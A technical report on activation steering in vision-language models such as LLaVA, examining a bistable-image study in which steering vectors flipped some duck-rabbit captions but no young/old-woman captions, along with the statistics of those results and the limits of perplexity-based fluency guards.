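# Activation steering of multimodal models: why an intervention at one layer flips some outputs and not others

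## How a vision-language model works and what a steering vector changes

Activation steering changes a neural network's output by adding a chosen vector to its internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers first applied it to text-only language models, and later to vision-language models, which take an image and a written prompt and reply in text. Some researchers use steering to control a model's behavior. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues), for example, proposes it as a way to reduce bias in a model's answers with little computation. Others use it as an experiment. If a model describes a drawing as a duck, and adding a "rabbit" vector makes it write "rabbit", then that vector has some influence on the answer. In vision-language models, steering changes some answers but not others,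 depending on what the model computes between receiving the image and writing the first word of its reply.

### From image to caption

Much of the research uses LLaVA, an open-source family of vision-language models. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced version 1.5, which connects two existing models, the vision encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, through a small network called the projector. CLIP was originally trained to give similar vectors to an image and the text that matches it.

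The duck-rabbit is a line drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit but rarely as both at once. Psychologists call such a picture a bistable image. To process the drawing, LLaVA-1.5 resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, 576 in all. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from all the other patches into each patch's vector, so the vector for a patch on the beak also comes to carry information about the rest of the head. The encoder has 24 layers and the 7-billion-parameter language model that follows it has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

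Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, notes that LLaVA-1.6 uses the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer, which is layer 22 counting from zero. A steering vector added to that output therefore goes straight to the projector without passing through another encoder layer.

The projector converts each patch vector into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. That size is 4,096 numbers in the 7B models that *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) examines. In the original LLaVA, the projector multiplied the encoder's output, Z, by a single matrix, W, to produce H = W·Z (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Version 1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, are the same size as word vectors but do not correspond to words (Neo, Ong and colleagues, *Towards Interpreting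 Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). For example, the image token for a patch of a car is not the vector for "car".

The language model receives the image tokens followed by the tokens of the prompt (a text token is a word or a piece of one). At each position in this sequence it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that vector. Neo and colleagues write the operation as

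h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is the output of the layer's attention, which brings in information from other positions, and f is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. The vision encoder has a residual stream of the same kind. One difference between the two networks is easy to overlook. In the encoder every patch can draw on every other patch, whereas in the language model a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Since the image tokens precede the question, nothing in the question can alter the vectors at the image positions. The question affects only what later positions take from them.

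After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This step, called unembedding, gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. The model selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the caption is complete.

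Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, observed this last stage for the duck-rabbit. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to list the animals in the image, started the reply with "I see a", and compared the probabilities of the next tokens. With the drawing upright, "bird" and the first piece of "duck" were more probable than the first piece of "rabbit". Rotating the drawing slightly reversed the order. Such measurements can detect changes that captions don't show, because the logit for "rabbit" can rise a good deal while "bird" stays on top and the caption remains the same.

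The language model contains nearly all of the system's parameters. In the 7B version of LLaVA-1.6, it has 6.74 billion, compared with 303.5 million in the vision encoder and 21 million in the projector (LLaVA, 2024). Models with this design differ in how many image tokens they use. LLaVA-1.6 also cuts large images into tiles and encodes each tile separately, producing up to 2,880 image tokens in the configuration used in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). InternVL3.5 merges each block of four neighbouring tokens into one, and *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports 256 image tokens for a single view. Steering all image tokens is therefore quite a different intervention in different models.

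Writers use "later layers" to mean either the whole language model, which comes after the vision encoder, or only the last layers within the language model. When Agate places the obstacle to steering downstream of the vision encoder, the claim covers the projector and all 32 layers of the language model. When Takatsuki and colleagues report that the logits for "bird" and "rabbit" rise sharply from about layer 20, they mean layer 20 of the language model, so the rise occurs in its last third or so. Layer numbers can also mislead. Agate steers at layer 22 of the vision encoder, whereas the layers that *Counting Circuits* (2026) lists as most important for counting objects in LLaVA-1.5, 14 and 22, are in the language model.

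### The steering update

Steering changes the residual stream at a chosen point:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the steering strength. Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions instead of thousands, with h = (2, −1, 0.5) and v = (0, 1, −0.5). At α = 4, we add (0, 4, −2) to h and get (2, 3, −1.5). At α = 0.5, we get (2, −0.5, 0.25), a much smaller move in the same direction. The first number stays at 2 because v has a zero there.

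Every later layer computes with the new vector and adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting it, so αv remains part of the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Each layer also computes its output from a shifted input, and that output can reinforce the shift, counteract it or barely respond to it. Although the update is simple addition, its effect on the answer is not, and that effect cannot be predicted from v alone.

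The formula leaves the choice of layers and token positions to the experimenter. The experimenter can add the vector at one layer or several, in the vision encoder or anywhere in the language model. The positions can be all the image tokens, a few of them, or the text tokens. The two choices depend on each other because, in the language model, a vector added at an image position can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries information from that position to the text.

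Strength is the hardest of these settings to compare between studies, because the effect of α depends on the lengths of v and h. Agate, for example, builds v by averaging 15 vectors. If those vectors had length one and were at right angles to each other, their average would have a length of about 0.26, and α = 16 would add a vector of length about 4. Whether that is a strong push depends on the length of h. Too strong a push makes the text incoherent, so experimenters pair the strength setting with a fluency guard.

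Activation steering comes from work on text models. Related work on extracting steering vectors appeared in 2022. In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts and added them to a language model's activations to change the sentiment of its text, among other things. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the later variants.

### Four ways to obtain a vector

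The most common recipe is a difference of class means. The experimenter collects activations for images of the target class and for images of the source class, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(target) − mean(source)

The subtraction removes whatever the two classes have in common. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) computed such vectors in LLaVA-1.6 for 50 random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added each vector at every image position of a language-model layer. When a photograph of hay bales on a farm was steered toward "pizza", the model described a picnic, so the outdoor setting survived the edit. However, the vector includes any regular difference between the two sets of images, even differences in background or lighting unrelated to the concept. Khayatan and colleagues also use a finer version, in which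 they group activations into clusters, one per concept, subtract one cluster centre from another, and look for the vectors that move answers most reliably toward the target.

A steering vector can also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a feature from activations. The probe calculates a score w·h + b and classifies the activation as, for example, "rabbit" if the score is above zero. The weights w point in the direction in which the score grows fastest, so w is a natural candidate for v. But adding αw to h always raises the score by α‖w‖². In the three-dimensional example, with w = (0, 1, −0.5) and b = 0, the score goes from −1.25 to 3.75 at α = 4, so the probe now classifies the activation as "rabbit" with high confidence, regardless of what the model then writes.

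The third source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a decoder row, the vector it adds to the sum. Agate trained an SAE with 65,536 features, at most 32 active at a time, on the encoder layer that LLaVA-1.6 reads. To find duck features, Agate compared images of only a duck with images of only a rabbit, kept the features that separated the two sets well, checked them against 10,000 patches from unrelated photographs, and retained 15. The duck vector is the mean of their decoder rows. Vectors built from decoder rows and from class means can have similar steering effects. Rajaram and colleagues rebuilt their mean-difference vectors from as few as 20 SAE features and kept most of the steering effect.

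A steering intervention can also be trained. *SteerVLM* adds a small module to the language model, with 0.14% as many parameters as the full system. For each token, the module calculates an adjustment from the current activation and the activations for a pair of opposed prompts, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling" and "Volunteering feels obligatory". Siyakumar and colleagues trained it on examples of the desired output, so it was selected for its effect, whereas means, probe weights and decoder rows select a direction for what it represents, and its effect has to be tested afterward. The success of a trained module is therefore weaker evidence of how the unmodified model represents a concept.

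| Study | Source of the vector | Where it enters | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | Mean of 15 SAE decoder rows | All patch positions, vision encoder layer 22 | 0.5 to 16, doubling at each step |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Difference of class means | All image tokens, one language-model layer at a time | Several values |
| Khayatan and colleagues | Difference of means or of cluster centres | One language-model layer | 1 by default |
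| Siyakumar and colleagues | Trained module | Token by token, several language-model layers | 1 in training, adjustable afterwards |

### Detecting a feature and testing its effect

Linear probes, SAE readings and the logit lens can find a feature in a model's activations, but they do not show that the feature affects the output.

A successful linear probe shows that a feature can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations. Rajaram and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all image positions and trained probes to name the ImageNet class; the probes performed about as well as classifiers built on dedicated vision networks. But they warn that probes often find directions that play no causal role in the model. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, placed probes in every layer of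 six small models, using simulated street scenes that differed in only one respect. The probes could detect the presence of an object from the middle of the vision encoder to the end of the language model, but found no explicit linear direction in the activations for an object's orientation. They call information absent when it is not linearly encoded, so it could still be present in some other form.

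SAE features also only describe what an activation contains. When a "rabbit" feature is active, the activation contains something that usually goes with rabbits, but that something may not affect the output. An SAE gives evidence about effects only when the experimenter uses it to intervene, for instance by adding a decoder row to the activation as a steering vector.

The logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding step, which the model normally applies only after its last layer (*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, 2026). The result is a list of the words closest to that vector. Neo and colleagues found that image tokens, which match no words when they enter the language model, move closer to relevant words, such as the name of the object in the patch, as they pass through its layers. A list with no sensible word is only weak evidence that a token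 has no interpretable content because, according to *LatentLens* (2026), earlier lenses of this type underestimate how much of the content of image tokens is interpretable.

Activation patching tests how activations affect a model's output by changing them. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run now gives the first run's answer. *Counting Circuits* did this layer by layer for the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. In LLaVA-1.5, patching changed the count to match the first run less and less often in deeper layers, which is consistent with the information having already moved to other positions.

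Ablation is a related test in which the experimenter erases activations instead of replacing them with those of another input. Neo and colleagues did this in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing the image tokens that cover an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576, with an average vector. The model then left the object out of about 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, and wrongly answered 87% of the questions about such objects that it had previously answered correctly. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same dependence on object tokens in three models. These results show that the model's answers depend on those tokens. Steering tests whether one direction within them decides between two possible answers, which ablation can't show because it erases everything in each vector.

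Takatsuki and colleagues used readings and interventions on the same model, and the results did not always match. The logit lens read some image tokens of the duck-rabbit as "bird" and others as "rabbit". Setting the tokens for one animal to zero reduced the probability of naming that animal almost to nothing, so the lens had identified tokens that affect the answer. The researchers then copied single image tokens from a picture of a duck beside a rabbit into the run on the duck-rabbit, to see which would make the model count two objects. A few tokens had a large effect, but most of the tokens that the lens read as "2" had hardly any.

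A flip after steering is therefore direct evidence of an effect, at least for that vector at that layer and strength. The absence of a flip is much harder to interpret. Agate found that features for "young woman" and "old woman" were active together in the vision encoder on most of the drawings that can be seen as either. Agate then added each direction in turn at the layer where the SAE had detected the features, but no caption committed to young or old. What can researchers conclude when they detect a feature at a layer but steering there does not change the answer?

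## The duck-rabbit experiment: which captions flipped and which did not

Agate investigated the stage at which a vision-language model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous picture. The June 2026 study used 83 bistable images and one model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. It first recorded the model's responses without steering, then looked for both interpretations in the vision encoder's output, and finally added steering vectors to that output. As steering toward "rabbit" increased from the weakest strength to the strongest, the number of duck-rabbits that the model called a rabbit rose from two to four out of twelve, while none of the young/old drawings flipped.

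### Responses without steering

Agate collected 3,320 responses, an average of 40 per image. Some came from a neutral prompt, which lets the model name either interpretation, both or neither. Others came from a forced-choice prompt, which requires one of the two. Agate sorts the results into three regimes. In the default-dominant regime, one interpretation prevails in the neutral captions. The duck-rabbits belong here, since the model usually calls them ducks. In the force-dominant regime, one interpretation clearly prevails only when the model must choose. In the force-balanced regime, the forced answers are split between the two interpretations.

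For ten images, the model didn't choose an interpretation in its neutral captions, but it chose one for all ten under the forced-choice prompt. The image tokens are identical under both prompts, so the change must arise in the language model. The result doesn't show that the model used the picture to choose. A model that has to answer "young" or "old" might produce the word its training text makes more likely, and it could choose just as readily if the image were blank.

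Of the images whose captions gave neither interpretation, the young/old drawings matter most for the steering experiment. Without steering, the captions described a woman but never specified whether she was young or old. Few of the models tested in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024), the source of 29 of Agate's images, mentioned the woman's age either, and most of those that did wrote "girl" or "young woman".

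Agate is inconsistent about which regime these drawings belong to. The abstract and a figure caption in the appendix call them force-balanced, but section 4.1 gives that label to the Necker cubes, wireframe cubes that a viewer can see in two orientations. The difference affects how surprising the steering result is. If forced answers about the woman's age divide evenly, the scores of the two answers are probably close together, and a small intervention should change the answer. If the answers are mostly "old", a failure to get "young" would be less surprising. However, the steering results are for captions, and an even split between two forced answers is weak evidence of how hard it is to get either word into a free description.

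### Finding both interpretations in the vision encoder

Agate's sparse autoencoder (SAE) accounted for 93% of the variance in the vision encoder's layer 22 output, measured on activations held back from training. The language model also receives the remaining 7%, which the SAE's features don't describe.

The single-interpretation pictures that Agate used to select features came mostly from SDXL, an image generator. SDXL worked poorly for some of the geometric figures, because a prompt such as "a cube seen from below" can produce an ambiguous picture. Agate therefore added computer-rendered solid cubes for that group and accepted only eight pictures for the descending stairs.

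| Group | Bistable images | Unambiguous images of each interpretation | Images steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 | 26 duck, 27 rabbit | 12 |
| Two faces or a vase | 16 | 21 faces, 27 vase | none |
| Face hidden in a scene | 15 | 27 face, 27 background | 10 |
| Young or old woman | 8 | 27 young, 27 old | 7 |
| Schroeder stairs (ascending or descending) | 4 | 25 ascending, 8 descending | none |
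| Necker cube | 14 | 27 from above, 15 from below | none |

These six groups contain 69 of the 83 images. The other 14 had no pair of feature sets to compare.

Agate scored each feature by its AUROC, which for the duck-rabbit is the probability that a randomly chosen duck picture activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen rabbit picture, with ties counting as half. The score is 0.5 if the feature doesn't separate the two classes and 1 if every duck picture activates it more strongly than every rabbit picture. When Agate recalculated the scores of the 15 retained features, leaving out one picture at a time, the median was at least 0.997 in every group. The features separated their own class from unrelated photographs about as well.

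These scores show that the features distinguish the two sets of pictures, but not what the features respond to. Generated pictures of young and old women probably differ in hair, skin and clothing, and a feature could score close to 1 by responding to any of these. Agate calls the features young-features and old-features because of the pictures that activate them.

An earlier version of the selection contained an error that Agate reports as a warning to others. An AUROC depends on ranking the pictures by activation, and most SAE features are exactly zero on most pictures, so the ranking has many ties. Agate's code ranked tied pictures in row order, with all the ducks before all the rabbits. If two ducks and two rabbits all scored zero, the ducks would get ranks 1 and 2 and the rabbits 3 and 4, so a feature that responds to neither animal would appear to distinguish rabbits from ducks perfectly.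 The faulty ranking produced 9,848 apparent rabbit features and only 208 apparent duck features. Agate switched to a SciPy function that gives tied values their average rank, 2.5 in this example, and the imbalance disappeared. Agate attributes the error to a NumPy sorting function that always preserves the order of ties, but NumPy's documentation guarantees this only when the user requests a stable sort. The steering vectors use the corrected features.

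Agate used 15 features for each interpretation and checked whether both sets were active on each bistable image. Both were active on 50 of the 69 images (72%), including all 12 duck-rabbits and 7 of the 8 young/old drawings. The remaining young/old drawing failed because the "old" features dominated. Agate steered only images that passed this test. If that rule also explains why Agate steered 10 of the 15 hidden-face images, the other 21 passes came from the 34 images in the three groups without steering.

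### Which captions changed

Agate steered each image toward each of its two interpretations, using the averaged decoder rows at six strengths, and generated one caption for each direction and strength, for a total of 348 steered captions across the 29 images. The table gives the number of captions that named the target interpretation, calculated from the rates Agate reports.

| Steered toward | Images | α = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
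|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Rabbit | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden face | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Background scene | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Young woman | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old woman | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without steering, nearly every caption named a duck, and steering toward "duck" left them that way. The duck row's apparent success, the greatest of any row, is therefore mostly the model's usual answer.

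Agate reports a rabbit flip rate of 33%, or 4 of 12 images. Two of the twelve captions already named a rabbit at α = 0.5, and that count didn't change until α = 4. The model would most likely have captioned those two drawings as rabbits without steering. If so, the strongest steering changed two captions, or 17%. The count is the same at α = 8 and α = 16, although the text at α = 8 is too degraded to pass Agate's fluency guard.

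The two rows contain some evidence that the direction of the vector matters. At α = 16, 11 drawings gave duck captions under one vector and 4 gave rabbit captions under the other. Since there were only 12 drawings, at least three must have counted as a duck in one run and a rabbit in the other. At α = 0.5, at least one must have. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a few captions might have named both animals and the duck-steered text at α = 16 fails the fluency guard.

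In the hidden-face pictures, parts of a landscape, such as trees, also form a face. Steering toward the face raised the count to 6 of 10, against a baseline of 30%. Steering toward the background reached 5 of 10, which only matched the 50% baseline, and the count was slightly lower at the four lower strengths. The face count also dropped from 4 to 3 when α rose from 0.5 to 1, which gives some idea of how much these numbers vary for reasons unrelated to the intended effect.

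The young/old drawings produced no flips in either direction at any strength, though their captions did change. At α = 16, one mentioned an exaggerated eyelash and "a large flowing hair accessory" that looked like a feather or a piece of fabric. Agate takes this as a sign that the vector affects how the model describes details such as hair and hats while leaving age out of the caption. The description may be partly accurate, since the best-known version of the drawing shows a woman with a feather in her headdress. Either way, the wording shifted, so changes made at layer 22 can get through the projector and alter the text.

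### Does the choice happen after the vision encoder?

Agate concludes that the "dominance bottleneck" lies downstream of the vision encoder. The encoder supplies both interpretations, and a later stage determines which of them, if any, reaches the caption. The young/old drawings support this conclusion because the features for both ages are active at the encoder's output, but the caption mentions neither age, even when either set of features is strengthened. Agate relates this gap between what is encoded and what is captioned to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of the duck-rabbit, in which seeing a figure differs from seeing it *as* a rabbit.

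Part of this claim holds for any vision-language model with this design, because the encoder produces no words and something after it must turn its output into "duck" or "rabbit". The claim is informative only if the encoder's output leaves the choice open, which the test for active features doesn't quite establish. Two sets of features can both be active while one is stronger, and the stronger set could already favour one answer before the language model runs. Changing the encoder's output seems to have changed the animal in a couple of the duck-rabbit captions, so for those drawings the balance between duck and rabbit features in the encoder probably contributes to the answer.

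The forced-choice responses support Agate's conclusion better than the steering does. With exactly the same image tokens, the language model abstains or commits depending only on the prompt, so the result doesn't rely on the quality of a steering vector. But this evidence concerns whether the model commits at all, and leaves open where it chooses between young and old once it has to commit.

Those two decisions are separate in the captions as well. A caption of the duck-rabbit nearly always names an animal, so the vector can flip it just by making one noun more likely than the other. A caption of a woman normally leaves out her age, so to get "a young woman", the vector has to make the model mention it. Agate's recipe selects the "young" features by comparison with old women, so it finds features that distinguish the two ages, not features that make a model mention age in the first place.

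The duck-rabbits and the young/old drawings therefore differ in at least two respects, the regime and the kind of word that a flip requires. With only one group of each, the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Agate also had 14 Necker cubes, with 15 features for each orientation, and section 4.1 of the study classes them as force-balanced. Steering them would have shown whether the failure extends to a second force-balanced group, although captions can leave out a cube's orientation as easily as a woman's age. A cleaner test would use a group of pictures in which the model abstains between two nouns.

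### How strong the evidence is

The difference between 4 of 12 and 0 of 7 looks large when written as percentages, 33% and 0%. The probabilities and intervals that follow were calculated for this report.

If steering worked equally well on both groups, and the four rabbit captions were scattered at random among the 19 drawings, all four would fall among the 12 duck-rabbits about 13% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small tables like this one, also counts the outcomes in the other direction that are no more likely, and gives a two-sided p of about 0.25. The difference between the groups is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Excluding the two drawings that already gave rabbit captions at α = 0.5 leaves 2 of 10 against 0 of 7, and p rises to about 0.49.

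Zero flips in seven young/old drawings is also consistent with a wide range of flip rates. With a true rate of 41%, all seven would still fail to flip 2.5% of the time, so a standard 95% interval runs from zero to about 41%. For the duck-rabbits, where 4 of 12 flipped, the interval runs from about 10% to 65%, so the two mostly overlap. If young/old drawings flipped at the 33% rate reported for the duck-rabbits, seven of them would produce no flips about 6% of the time. At the lower rate of 2 in 12, they would produce none about 28% of the time.

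Agate generated 84 steered captions for the young/old drawings, from seven images, six strengths and two directions, and none stated an age. Because the same seven drawings recur throughout, the captions aren't 84 independent trials and can't narrow the interval for other drawings. But they make it unlikely that the zero at α = 16 was due to chance in one set of captions. It is reasonable to believe that these vectors, in this range of strengths, don't make LLaVA-1.6 mention age in captions of these seven pictures. The comparison with the duck-rabbit is weaker, and more images would have helped. If Agate had steered 13 young/old drawings and still seen no flips, the same Fisher test would have given p of about 0.04.

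The duck-rabbit effect is also uncertain on its own. If two captions changed to "rabbit" between the weakest and strongest settings and none changed back, a sign test gives a p of 0.5, the chance that two coin tosses match. For the hidden faces, an increase from 3 to 6 with no reversals gives 0.25. A p below 0.05 requires at least six changes, all in the same direction.

Having only one caption per condition makes this worse. In the unsteered part of the study, Agate had enough responses per image to see how often the model named each interpretation. In the steered part, a single caption has to represent the model's tendency. If the model samples its words, a vector could raise the probability of "rabbit" from 5% to 40% and still produce a duck caption, while a tiny change near 50% could produce a flip. If the model always picks the most probable word, repeating the run would give the same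 caption, and only the word probabilities would show the shift. Either way, the counts can hide a real effect or exaggerate a small one.

Agate also didn't run a control with random vectors of the same length. The duck-rabbit is easy to disturb, and the reversal that Takatsuki and colleagues produced with a slight rotation also occurred in the model that Agate used. If random vectors of that length also turn two duck captions into rabbit captions, the flips aren't evidence about rabbit features. The vector toward "duck" is a partial substitute, since it was built similarly and left 11 of 12 duck captions in place. But it pushes toward the answer that the model already gives, so it can't show what an unrelated disturbance would do.

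Work on text models has begun to require such controls. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires a causal claim about a steering direction to pass three tests. The direction must raise the target's score relative to a control concept, the control concept's own direction must reverse the effect, and random directions must do neither. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each steering vector with five random vectors of equal length and subtracts their effect from the result. Agate's two-way steering resembles the second of the three tests, but the duck-rabbit captions start so close to the maximum for "duck" that there is little room to see a reversal.

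The setting α = 16 may also have been a stronger push toward "rabbit" than toward "young", because Agate's α multiplies the averaged decoder rows directly, and the length of that average depends on how closely the rows align. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* instead scales every vector to a fixed fraction of the length of the activation it modifies. The captions of the young/old drawings were still within the fluency guard at α = 16, so the experiment ended before Agate found the limit for that group.

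The features come from a single SAE, and another training run might have produced different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language-model activations, changing only the random seed. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common across seeds. TopK SAEs, the type Agate used, keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and they depended more on the seed than an older type did. The 30% figure comes from a language model, so it may not carry over to CLIP.

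Unstable features can still be useful for steering, but they may be weak. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained SAE. Features that reliably reappeared carried most of the information that mattered for reconstructing activations and for the model's predictions, while the others had little effect individually. The researchers also found that groups of unstable features can cover the same small region of activation space across training runs, even when no single feature matches. An average of 15 features might benefit from that, or it might mix a few influential features with a dozen that do almost nothing. Agate selected the features by how well they separate pictures, a criterion that doesn't measure their effect on captions. If the "young" vector contained more weak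 features than the "rabbit" vector, the captions for the young/old drawings would fail to flip for a reason specific to this SAE.

Finally, the experiment tests only one place, near the end of the encoder. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing SAE features works best in CLIP's middle layers, although its tasks used only CLIP and no captions. A vector added in the middle would pass through several more encoder layers, which could spread its effect into other features the language model uses.

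## Fluency guards: ruling out changes that only break the text

A steering vector can make a model write "rabbit" without describing a rabbit. If the steering is strong enough, the caption may repeat the same word until it reaches the length limit. In Agate's experiment, another language model, Qwen3-8B, classified each caption by the interpretation it named. Its labels matched manual labels for at least 95% of the 30 captions checked in each phase. But a nonsensical caption can still name the target interpretation, so a flip rate alone can include broken captions as successful flips. A fluency guard is meant to exclude these captions, and the choice of guard partly determines how many flips a study reports.

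### Why strong steering breaks text

A layer rescales its input to a standard size before attention and again before the feed-forward network. Suppose the residual stream h has length 10 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. Adding a vector of length 1 gives a sum of length 10.05, so rescaling the sum to 10 barely shrinks the part from h. Adding a vector of length 30 gives a sum of length 31.6, and rescaling that to 10 shrinks the part from h to 3.2. The next operation then receives everything the model had computed so far at about a third of its usual strength.

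The direction of the sum also matters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's activations lie on or near a thin surface within the much larger activation space. A long step in a fixed direction moves the activation off that surface, and the remaining layers are more likely to process it incorrectly.

According to the theory in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a very large α can concentrate the output probability on a few tokens, and the text may stop depending on the prompt. Each repeated word then makes further repetition more likely, because it joins the context from which the model predicts the next word. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found this collapse into repetition in models with 1 billion parameters, which produced output such as "contentment contentment".

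These accounts come from text-only models, where experimenters usually add the vector at word positions. Agate's vector changes only the image tokens. The language model can therefore keep writing grammatical English about an image it receives in distorted form. Steering in the vision encoder may damage a caption's content well before its grammar, and a fluency guard would then detect the damage late.

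### Perplexity and the perplexity ratio

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens) )

The expression in brackets is the mean negative log-likelihood. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

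If each word in the caption "A small brown duck" is one token, and the scoring model assigns the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean negative log-likelihood is 1.498 and the perplexity is 4.47. If steering changes only "duck" to "rabbit", and the scoring model assigns "rabbit" a probability of 0.05, the perplexity rises to 5.32. The perplexity ratio is then 5.32 / 4.47 = 1.19, just inside Agate's limit of 1.2. If the probability of "rabbit" is 0.045 instead, the perplexity is 5.46 and the ratio is 1.22, so the guard rejects the same caption even though "A small brown rabbit" is good English.

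The result in this example also depends heavily on length. A ratio of 1.2 lets the probability of the whole text fall by a factor of 1.2 per token, which is about 2.1 for four tokens and about 1,470 for forty. A single surprising noun can therefore disqualify a short caption, even though a long caption with the same noun can easily pass.

### The guard in the duck-rabbit experiment

Agate accepts a steering strength only if the steered caption's perplexity is at most 1.2 times that of the unsteered caption. The table gives the reported ratios, with those above the limit in bold.

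| Steered toward | α = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.98 | **1.33** | **1.75** |
| Rabbit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.19 | **1.44** | 1.06 |
| Hidden face | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Background scene | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| Young woman | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Old woman | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

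In the rabbit row, steering fails the guard at α = 8, with a ratio of 1.44, but passes comfortably at α = 16, with a ratio of 1.06. At both settings, 4 of 12 captions name a rabbit. If stronger steering steadily degraded the text, the ratio would be higher at α = 16, as it is in the duck row. With only 12 captions per setting, one or two strange captions at α = 8 could account for the difference. Some captions at α = 16 may also have become repetitive, which would lower their perplexity, but Agate reports no measure of repetition to test this.

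The headline flip rate of 33% depends on that one ratio. Without the result at α = 16, the strongest setting that passes is α = 4, where 3 of 12 captions named a rabbit.

A ratio for a whole group can also hide what happened to the captions that flipped. If the group's ratio is the mean of its captions' ratios, four rabbit captions at 1.3 and eight others at 0.94 would give 1.06, and the group would pass even though every rabbit caption was over the limit.

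The young/old drawings never triggered the fluency guard. The ratio peaked at 1.17, and in the "old" direction it fell from 1.11 to 1.06 between the last two settings. Agate writes that the captions "degrade fluency before flipping", but the table shows no loss of fluency beyond the study's own limit, and no caption flipped, so the table can't show that a loss came before a flip. The sweep ended at α = 16. Finding no flips up to the point where the text breaks would have been much stronger evidence that these captions resist steering. Since Agate doubled α at every step, testing 32 and 64 might have been enough to reach that point.

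The hidden-face results are incomplete for the same reason. Their ratios stayed near 1 throughout, and the number of captions that mentioned the face was still rising at α = 16.

### Bad captions that pass and good ones that fail

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity as a measure of fluency in text-only models in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They steered eight language models (four base models and their instruction-tuned versions) toward 60 concepts such as "carrot" and "golf", and also tried prompting and fine-tuning. They generated 1,000 texts for each combination of model, method and concept, and a large language model scored the texts for fluency. Across the combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0.

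In their examples, "Carrots are carrot" repeated several times had a perplexity of 4.29, a normal sentence about London's financial district had 14.41, and the question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31. If the London sentence were the unsteered text, the repetition would have a perplexity ratio of 0.30 and pass, while the question would have a ratio of 3.5 and fail. The repetition would also pass a check for the concept, because it was more similar to the word "carrot" than a well-formed passage about carrots was.

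The study of emotion steering in small models found the same reversal when it compared strong with weak steering. The perplexity ratio was 1.7 for GPT-2, whose output the study classed as coherent, but 0.6 and 0.3 for two 1-billion-parameter Gemma models whose output had collapsed into repeated words. A limit of 1.2 would have rejected GPT-2's coherent output and accepted the repeated words from both Gemma models.

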